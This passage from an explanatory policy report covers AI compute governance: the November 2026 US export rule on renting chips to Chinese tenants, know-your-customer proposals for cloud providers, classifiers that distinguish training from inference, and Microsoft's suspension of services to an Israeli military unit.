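To find out who is renting, the chip seller must obtain information about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The seller therefore checks on the cloud company, whereas earlier proposals for cloud KYC relied on the cloud company to do the checking.

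According to National Law Review, the reference to ownership is meant to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers intermediaries, such as a customer from an unlisted country that is training a model for a Chinese company. This is much harder for a seller to discover, since the customer's ownership records would not reveal the Chinese company's involvement.

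If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the government presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The rules still apply after delivery, so an operator that bought chips for European customers needs permission before using them to provide Chinese customers with computing power above the threshold.

Operators that were already providing "significant" computing power to such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that don't "face future export restrictions". Nvidia's limit, by contrast, did not affect existing contracts. Officials decide licence applications case by case, so an operator can't be sure of keeping its tenants.

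#### Exceptions and extra countries

Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed, is exempt. The seller must report the arrangement, and the system may only rank, filter or suggest. WilmerHale notes that a system designed or used to generate new content does not qualify. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips for its shopping recommendations, but would lose the exemption if it also ran a chatbot on them. Enforcing this would require checking what the chips were doing, which is difficult without the customer's cooperation.

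The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so an American hyperscaler expanding in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian neocloud. The exemption does not cover the 12,000,000 TPP limit, which applies to all data centres outside the United States, regardless of who owns them. Data centres in the United States are not subject to that limit because chips installed there have not left the country.

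#### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close US allies and caps on imports by many other countries. Its exception for small orders allowed each recipient 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold, although the old limit applied to chips delivered and the new one applies to chips available to particular companies.

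After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. For the next eighteen months, companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied. The repeal also removed a control on exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed models, so the replacement focuses on hardware and its users.

### Two sites and two tests

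Nvidia's rule is based on the Chinese share of a company's business, while the government's threshold is based on how much computing power Chinese companies can use. Suppose both tests count chips, each H100 has about 15,800 TPP, and each neocloud has only one site.

The first neocloud has 10,000 H100s and rents 40% of them to Chinese companies. It passes Nvidia's test comfortably, with 60% of its business elsewhere. But the Chinese tenants have 4,000 chips:

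4,000 × 15,800 = 63.2 million TPP

This is more than five times the legal threshold, so anyone who knowingly supplies the site with more advanced chips needs a licence.

The second neocloud has only 1,000 H100s and rents 60% of them to Chinese companies. It fails Nvidia's test, but its Chinese tenants have just 600 chips:

600 × 15,800 = 9.48 million TPP

This is about a fifth below the threshold. Nvidia would refuse to supply the smaller neocloud, even though the larger one gives Chinese developers almost seven times as much computing power.

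A percentage is a poor way to limit what Chinese developers can train, because the computing power it permits grows with the size of the site. At a 49% Chinese share, any site with more than about 1,550 H100s exceeds the threshold. The first neocloud could add Chinese tenants without breaking Nvidia's rule if it also found enough other customers. A percentage works better for identifying operators that exist mainly to serve China, which may have been what Nvidia wanted.

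The second neocloud may still be in legal trouble. In October 2023 the government banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and most companies took this to mean chips that the entity would receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that the ban always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was the "primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. If one Chinese company rents all 600 chips, it is the primary user, however few TPP are involved. If three companies rent 200 each, none has a majority, and it is unclear from the wording whether the ban applies.

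That 50% line is very close to Nvidia's. No public evidence shows that Nvidia knew how officials read the 2023 rule, and half is an obvious threshold to choose. But a customer that followed the 51% rule, counted in chips, would also have complied with the officials' interpretation. If Nvidia had that interpretation in mind, the 51% rule was partly a precaution against liability for past and future sales, as well as a gesture to Washington.

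### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers disagree about whether the government could do all this without a new law. The strongest evidence that it could not is the government's own earlier advice. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), says the bureau concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power.

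The government's best answer is that the rule regulates chips. Officials have long been able to make an export licence depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, and a condition about who rents the chips resembles one about military use. The bureau announced the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. Wiley accepts that the rule does not entirely reverse the earlier position, though the rule narrows it considerably.

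This argument is fairly convincing when a seller is about to ship new chips. It is weaker when a foreign operator already owns its chips and rents them to a Chinese company, because the chips don't move, though the change of use counts under the rule as a "transfer" within the country where they are located. WilmerHale also notes that the government did not identify which existing prohibition the licences for current operators would lift. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past rentals "contestable", and these may be the most open to challenge because companies had relied on official advice. The bureau nevertheless urges companies to report themselves if they broke the 2023 rule as the bureau now interprets it.

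Congress could settle the question for future rentals by passing the Remote Access Security Act. If the Senate does not approve it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In the meantime, an operator could challenge the rule in court, but winning would not require anyone to sell the operator chips.

### Sellers refuse any Chinese tenants

On 26 November, days after the rule took effect, CNBC reported that some companies selling Nvidia's chips had set a stricter limit, telling neoclouds they could not buy more chips if they rented any of their capacity to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* attributes this to two unnamed people and adds that neither Nvidia nor the bureau immediately responded to CNBC. The report does not name the sellers, and there is no sign that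 Nvidia had abandoned its own limit of about half.

A neocloud that rents 100 H100s to a single Chinese tenant provides it with about 1.6 million TPP, or 13% of the legal threshold. The new rule does not require a licence to send more chips to that site. But the seller would have to establish who owns the tenant, whether the site is linked to others, and whether any other customer is working for a Chinese company. A mistake could cost the seller far more than losing the sale, particularly when other buyers are waiting. Refusing everyone with Chinese tenants is cheaper than investigating them, and the neocloud has little recourse if all its suppliers refuse.

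Chinese customers may be hard to replace. CNBC's sources said sellers seemed to be looking for new customers for GPUs originally meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. TechRadar reported that a Singapore-based cloud company had already complained about the 51% rule because it had difficulty finding enough international customers outside the United States. Its representative said strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

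Losing those tenants also makes smuggling more tempting. TechRadar puts the price of a rack of B300s at about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) also gives $2.8 million as the black-market price. At those prices, a smuggler who bought four racks for $2.4 million and had three seized by customs could sell the fourth and still make a total profit of $400,000, before transport and bribes.

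Renting had been cheaper and less risky for Chinese developers than buying smuggled chips. As rentals become scarcer, some developers will probably offer more for smuggled chips, and neoclouds with idle chips will have more reason to sell them. Four days after CNBC's report, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location software, which could help expose such sales.

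## The proposal that clouds check who trains large models

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies check any customer, American or foreign, that rented enough computing power to train one of the most capable models. The check would depend on the size of the job, whereas the export rules of November 2026 make chip sellers find out whether a foreign data centre's tenants are Chinese. Heim and colleagues developed the proposal in 2024, adding ways for cloud companies to monitor training runs and stop those that broke the rules.

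Both papers recommend that governments make these checks compulsory. But the checks rely mostly on information and powers that cloud providers already have, so a provider could adopt many of them on its own.

### A check borrowed from banks

Microsoft had made a similar proposal in May 2023 in its policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which called on governments to license both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres they use. The paper also adapted the banks' KYC duty to AI. Developers would have to know which cloud their model ran on, companies selling access to the model would have to know their customers, and the public would be able to recognise AI-generated content. Microsoft had a commercial reason to prefer a legal duty to voluntary checks, since a legal duty would stop rival clouds from winning customers by asking fewer questions.

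Egan and Heim outlined the checks a cloud provider might make. A customer would provide its incorporation papers, name its directors, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or substantially controlled it. The provider would check these details against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. Warning signs would include unexplained funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models needed. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government and keep records of the customers it refused.

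The duty would begin at a threshold measured in FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so few customers would reach the threshold, and those that did could afford the paperwork. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

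A customer's total computing use grows over time, so a provider may not know at the start who will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access at 100% if they haven't passed the check. They expect few borderline cases, since most customers use far less or far more computing power than the threshold. Anyone who wants thousands of chips also has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, which gives the provider time to ask questions before the work starts.

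For more than a decade after the US introduced reporting duties for banks in the early 1970s, regulators hardly enforced them and few banks complied. Reporting increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion. Some customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called "structuring". Cloud customers would probably split large training runs in the same way.

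### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

Heim and colleagues give cloud companies four roles, starting with security. The provider would protect the buildings, machines and network that customers use for training, because a stolen model is a loss to its developer and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Providers already do much of this because customers expect it. Heim and colleagues consider the usual defences adequate against opportunistic thieves if the customer also follows good practice, but almost certainly too weak against government-backed hackers.

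As record keepers, providers would store data on who used how much computing power. Investigators could consult it after an accident or a crime, for example to find out who had trained a harmful model. This is the least intrusive role because nobody needs to examine the records without a reason.

Verification requires the provider to check what customers tell it. If a company says it is renting 10,000 chips to run a chatbot, the provider would confirm the company's identity and check whether the chip usage looks like a chatbot's. If something did not fit, it could ask for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual transfer.

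Enforcement is technically the easiest role, since providers already control access to their machines. Heim and colleagues want to keep it separate from verification. A provider might act on a police tip without having detected anything itself, or it might detect a breach and report the customer instead of cutting off access. Providers can't yet block one model while leaving the customer's other work alone, because they can't see which model the machines are running.

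### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Cloud companies collect information to bill customers, prevent fraud and keep machines working. Heim and colleagues based their account of this data collection on privacy policies, other public material and interviews with six providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal | Can the customer falsify it? |
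|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | The likely type and amount of work | Partly, by making the work less efficient |
| Activity of chips and memory inside each machine | Some providers do | The same, in more detail | Partly, by making the work less efficient |
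| Code, training data and model settings | No | What the customer is building and how | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest information to fake, but also the least specific. They reliably show how large a job could have been, but not whether the customer trained a model to write software or to design proteins.

The provider sees less when it rents out "bare metal", whole machines on which the customer controls all the software. It can still measure traffic between machines because it controls the network, but it may have to rely on the customer's software for readings from inside the machines.

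A customer could choose to prove more. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area whose contents even the cloud company cannot read. The chip can sign a statement about what happened there, which in principle would let a developer prove that it had run a certain safety test without showing anyone the model. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

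### Counting the computation

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider's bill would cover:

10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $43 million. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the customer cannot have done more than:

21.6 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Chips never sustain their peak speed in practice because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large training run, the total is:

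7.7 × 10²⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A provider can improve on the assumed 40% if it has measurements from the machines.

Two laws now in force use thresholds of this kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws place duties on developers and don't require cloud companies to check how much computation their customers use for training.

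The estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁵ is about three times the EU threshold and less than a third of California's, which is 10²⁶. The ceiling of 7.7 × 10²⁵ is also below California's threshold, but it assumes that the customer did not use 8-bit numbers. Many developers now use them for part of their training, and an H100 works twice as fast with them. That raises the ceiling to about 1.5 × 10²⁶, so the bill alone cannot rule out that this rental produced a model covered by the California law. A provider that wants a safe upper limit must base it on the chip's fastest format, whatever format the customer says it is using.

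The EU threshold is difficult for a different reason. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as actually training it, because developers try out many versions. The Commission lets developers leave exploratory research out of the count. If the customer used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the part that counts could be anywhere from about 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁵, which could be below or above the threshold. The provider would know to ask how much counts, but only the developer could tell it.

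These calculations are sensitive to their inputs, and published estimates can be wrong. Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. If each chip performs 989 trillion operations a second, 60,000 would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, and roughly 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A regulator that used the higher figure to decide which customers to watch would miss some that could cross the threshold.

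### Telling training from inference

A company that rents 10,000 chips to serve a popular chatbot could use as much computation as one training a new model. To tell them apart, a provider can first check the order, since tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections suggest training. During a large training run, the chips are usually busy at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A chatbot receives user requests throughout the day, and demand rises and falls.

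Heim and colleagues propose that a provider ask large customers to declare what they are doing, then check the declaration against the result of an automatic classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to recognise types of work. Staff would investigate unclear cases. Earlier classifiers reached about 95% accuracy on research computers, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

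Newer classifiers do better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine Nvidia GPU models. They took nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, and did not look at code or data. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a 30-second stretch was training. It also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data.

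The classifier mistook about 3% of the non-training stretches for training. If a provider examined one stretch from each of 1,000 jobs, ten of which were training, the classifier would probably flag all ten and about 30 others, so about three-quarters of the flagged jobs would not be training. The provider could reduce false alarms by watching each job for weeks, unless the same harmless job kept looking like training. It could also check only its largest customers, among whom training is more common.

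The classifier performed worse when Rahman and Tajdari tried to fool it. It caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguised runs, which were of kinds missing from its training examples. However, disguising a run usually slows it down, which is expensive when the chips cost tens of millions of dollars. Rahman and Tajdari argue that runs on many GPUs are harder to hide because the connections between the chips provide extra evidence, but their largest experiments used eight GPUs, and the runs that interest regulators use thousands.

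Software readings are only useful if the provider can trust them. A bare-metal customer might be able to forge them, but an ordinary cloud customer would find this hard because it does not control the layer of software beneath its own. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested an alternative that does not depend on software. They put a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

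Training was recognisable partly because the chip's power use drops briefly each time it updates the model's parameters. Every training recording in the experiment contained at least one such update. In a large commercial run, updates could be more than five seconds apart, so a sensor might need to record for longer. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, not the much larger job of training one from scratch.

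### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. For example, the model might generate several answers to a math problem. A program then scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, even though it is part of training.

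The share of inference can be large. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the software learns from every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the computation. If it discards three answers out of four, the model generates four tokens for each one it learns from, and generation's share becomes:

(4 × 2) ÷ (4 × 2 + 6) ≈ 57%

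Generating answers often takes an even larger share of chip time, because a model writes them one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic idle. Developers can generate the answers on separate chips, using the same kind of software that runs a chatbot. A classifier that examined one of these chips would correctly label the work as inference, so the provider would leave it out of the training total.

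This would matter under the EU's AI Act because one of its recitals includes generating synthetic data in the computation used for training. A cloud provider that counted only what looked like training could therefore conclude that a run was below 10²⁵ FLOP when it was above that level under the Act. Counting every chip-hour would avoid that mistake but could make running an ordinary chatbot look like a huge training run.

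Traffic between machines might help distinguish reinforcement learning from an ordinary chatbot service, which doesn't need to send new parameters repeatedly from the chips that update the model to the chips that generate answers. But a developer may also be training a model to browse the web or use other companies' software, so low outside traffic is no longer a reliable sign of training. It is uncertain how well classifiers would detect reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari list supervised training and fine-tuning among their ordinary training runs, but not reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test it either.

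*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the problem that developers can make a finished model perform better by giving it more computation while it answers. The distinction between training and inference may therefore become a poor guide to which customers need attention. Identity checks would still work, because a provider can ask who is renting 10,000 chips regardless of what the chips are doing.

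### Privacy, split runs and private data centres

Cloud customers have good reason to object to more monitoring. Information about a cluster, even without code or data, can reveal when a company is preparing a new model and how large it will be. This is especially sensitive when the cloud company competes with the customer. Governments may demand the information too. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

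Their main reply is that the scheme would cover only a few large companies. Data protection law mainly protects individuals and is less strict about corporate information. Providers could also keep the records themselves and contact regulators only when they had reason to suspect a violation. This is a good answer for the millions of small customers the scheme would not cover. It would help a large developer that rents from a rival only if the rival kept the monitoring data from its own AI teams, which the developer would find hard to check.

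A customer could also divide its work among several providers so that none saw the whole. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a new model needs 10²⁷, the developer would need more than ten providers with enough chips to stay below the threshold at each. Few providers are that large, and coordinating so many would be slow and conspicuous. But this argument applies only to runs far above the threshold, since a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP between two providers.

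Splitting a training run across several clouds has also become easier since 2024. Chips at different sites once had to exchange corrections so often that slow connections made joint training impractical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer methods make this considerably more feasible because they need much less communication. It describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain. A provider might notice regular traffic to another company's data centre, but would struggle to interpret it without that company's help.

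If a developer used several providers one after another, each provider could look at the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 20 days at 40% utilisation uses about 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but at that rate it would cross the threshold within a month. The provider could therefore check the customer's identity before the total reached the threshold.

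Otherwise, providers would need to compare customer lists. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information. They suggest that the government publish guidance, as it did when it said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to break the law. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. This would help only if the customer had used the same identity with both companies or if the companies had traced its real owners.

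The most serious gap is at the companies with the most chips. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can check them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each has a financial interest in a customer's progress. Heim and colleagues want the scheme to cover computing power that companies use internally, and suggest government inspections, a whistleblower programme, and licences for cloud providers. These are reasonable measures, but they rely on a regulator. If providers ran the scheme voluntarily, developers that rent from an independent company would face the most scrutiny and the largest companies the least.

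### What providers could do now, and what they do

A cloud company could adopt several parts of the proposal immediately. It could verify who owns any customer that wants more than a certain number of chips, ask what the chips are for, and keep a running total of the customer's computing use in FLOP. It could also change its terms to require notice before a large training run, or evidence that the developer follows certain safety practices. Customers with negotiated contracts might have to agree to the change.

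Such a rule would be a default limit. Providers can also act case by case under their existing terms, as Microsoft did when it cut off an Israeli military unit. But a provider acting alone could lose a $43 million order to a competitor that asks fewer questions. It also could not be sure that antitrust law allowed it to share customer information with that competitor, and it could not make foreign clouds or private data centres follow the same rules.

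Public information about current checks is limited. In early 2024, the policies of AWS, Microsoft, Google and smaller providers allowed them to collect names, contact details, payment information and, in some cases, government identity documents. They used much of this to bill customers and detect fraud. US sanctions law bars American providers from serving certain people and companies, so they have to screen their customers.

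All three hyperscalers also set quotas on the number of GPUs that an account can rent, and new customers generally have to request an increase before they can use many of the most powerful ones. These quotas already limit computing power by default, but they are meant to ration scarce chips and stop fraudsters from running up bills they won't pay. Staff who review requests for more chips could also ask about training. Egan and Heim think that providers may already run something like a KYC check for their biggest contracts, to make sure they will be paid. Providers would learn little from such a check about whether a customer's model will be safe.

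### The unfinished US rule

The US government came closest to requiring know-your-customer (KYC) checks by cloud providers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to the law firm Blank Rome, these companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those known to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted access for particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions.

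The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said cloud companies "should have the burden of knowing who their biggest customers are", according to Asia Financial's *US Plans New Rules for Cloud Firms*. The proposal would have required them to certify their compliance each year. It defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something was true, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. Deliberately ignoring evidence would not have excused a company from reporting, because officials could have inferred awareness from it.

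Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule would have required an identity check on a foreign customer renting one small server, but not on an American company training the world's largest model. Critics said that checking every foreign customer would harm privacy and the competitiveness of US providers while doing little to stop cyberattacks. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the reporting duty could discourage international collaboration.

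The proposal rested on two executive orders, President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, removing the basis for the AI reporting duty. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on text collected in March 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

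California came close to adopting a version that covered domestic customers. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and the law California adopted a year later left out the requirements for cloud companies.

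Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the November 2026 export rule revived customer checks, but only at foreign data centres and only to find ties to China or other listed countries. The rule doesn't cover an American developer renting 10,000 H100s in Texas, and the developer's cloud company can decide whether to ask what the chips are for.

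## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence that supported parts of a newspaper report on mass surveillance. This is the clearest case of a large cloud provider enforcing its terms against a government, and almost none of the initial evidence came from Microsoft's own checks.

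### The archive in the Netherlands

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked company documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. They reported that the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area of Azure built for the unit.

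Until then, Unit 8200 had stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. On Azure, it had room for the calls of millions of people. Intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of it may have belonged to other units. A later Guardian report, which the Irish Examiner republished as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes.

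Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's findings soon made that denial hard to believe.

### Two reviews with different results

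Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once, after earlier press reports. It reviewed the work internally and hired an outside firm to find further facts. Microsoft and the firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

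On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review, saying the report had raised "additional and precise allegations". The law firm Covington & Burling led the review, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review was still under way but had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, the accounts through which a customer buys and manages Azure services.

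Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's services about four months after its first review had cleared the ministry. The two reviews may have reached different results partly because the first focused on whether the technology had been used to target or harm people, while the Guardian's report directed the second to particular data in a particular country.

### What the business records could reveal

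Smith said Microsoft never looked at the ministry's content. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* also lists contracts.

Such records can confirm a report like the Guardian's, but they are not enough to produce one. A cloud company's billing records show how much data a customer stores, in which country, and which AI services the customer pays for. They don't show whether 8,000 terabytes of data are intercepted calls or drone video, or whose words the translation software translated. Smith acknowledged this problem when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Billing records would be no better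 for enforcing a rule about the purpose of an AI model.

These privacy commitments do not fully explain why Microsoft missed the archive, because the company knew that its customer was an intelligence agency. According to the Guardian's documents, Unit 8200 had told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. Microsoft engineers worked with the unit daily. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but could easily have worked it out because they knew that it was audio and that the unit had run out of space.

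If that account is right, some employees had good reason to suspect a breach, and Microsoft failed to pass what they knew to the people who enforce its terms. Without reading customers' files, the company could have asked the unit in 2021 what it planned to store, and refused the project if the answer was unsatisfactory. It had a commercial reason not to press the matter, since the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to an estimate in internal documents from 2023.

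### The term, the suspension and what continued

Microsoft based the cut-off on its ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The ban is a default limit because it applies to every customer, whereas disabling one unit's services was a partial cut-off. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the ministry was bound by the company's general terms, acceptable use policy and code of conduct for AI services. Neither the summary nor Microsoft's statements of August and September 2025 quote the relevant clause, so it is unclear how much surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance, or whether a court order would make a difference.

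Microsoft was also careful about what it accused the customer of. The Guardian's sources said the company had privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service. In public, Smith did not name the unit and described the cut-off as a step to "ensure compliance". Microsoft later said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was permitted. Without examining the recordings, the company could probably do no more than suspend services on strong suspicion and invite an explanation, because it couldn't prove what was in the files.

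Most of the relationship continued. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. In June 2026 the company was still providing the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. Translation can be useful for surveillance, as the Associated Press had reported that the military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages, which it transcribed and translated.

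The ministry also has a software licence contract worth about $125 million, signed in 2024 and running until 2027. Middle East Eye found it in Israeli budget documents, according to Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*. The documents do not specify the software or the parts of the military that use it.

The military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent the surveillance work from moving to one of them. Microsoft may have had a plan it did not want to reveal to the military. But without looking at content, it would have to watch for signs such as a sudden increase in storage, which a customer could avoid by moving the data gradually.

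### Where the recordings went

An anonymous Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off had done "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had an interest in playing down the loss, but the claim is plausible because the recordings had apparently been gone for weeks by 25 September. The Guardian's sources said the data left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report.

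Moving so much data that quickly is feasible for a large organisation. A terabyte is a trillion bytes and a byte is eight bits, so over a connection carrying 100 billion bits a second, 8,000 terabytes would take:

(8,000 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹¹ = 640,000 seconds ≈ 7.4 days

To keep the archive from being moved, Microsoft would have had to freeze it almost as soon as the Guardian published its report, before any review could establish whether the report was true. Freezing a government's intelligence files because of a news article would alarm many other customers, but if the files leave, investigators may lose evidence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are there. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft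 in Ireland*, the complaint alleges that Microsoft facilitated war crimes and obscured evidence of illegal data processing.

The data's destination is unconfirmed. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to use AWS, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. Microsoft's final summary, citing press reports, says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competing cloud. In June 2026 a technician resigning from a Microsoft data centre in Italy alleged in a mass email that Microsoft itself had transferred data from Europe to Israel. NDTV's *Microsoft Powered Genocide* reports the email but gives no independent evidence for the claim.

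If the recordings did go to Amazon, that company might be unable to do what Microsoft did. Amazon and Google have supplied the Israeli government's main cloud since 2021 under a contract called Nimbus. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, leaked documents indicate that Nimbus forbids both companies from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if their own policies change. Microsoft was free to act partly because it had lost the competition for that contract and the ministry used Azure on what Microsoft calls standard commercial terms. It is not known whether Nimbus would cover Unit 8200's archive.

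### Reporters, employees and European law

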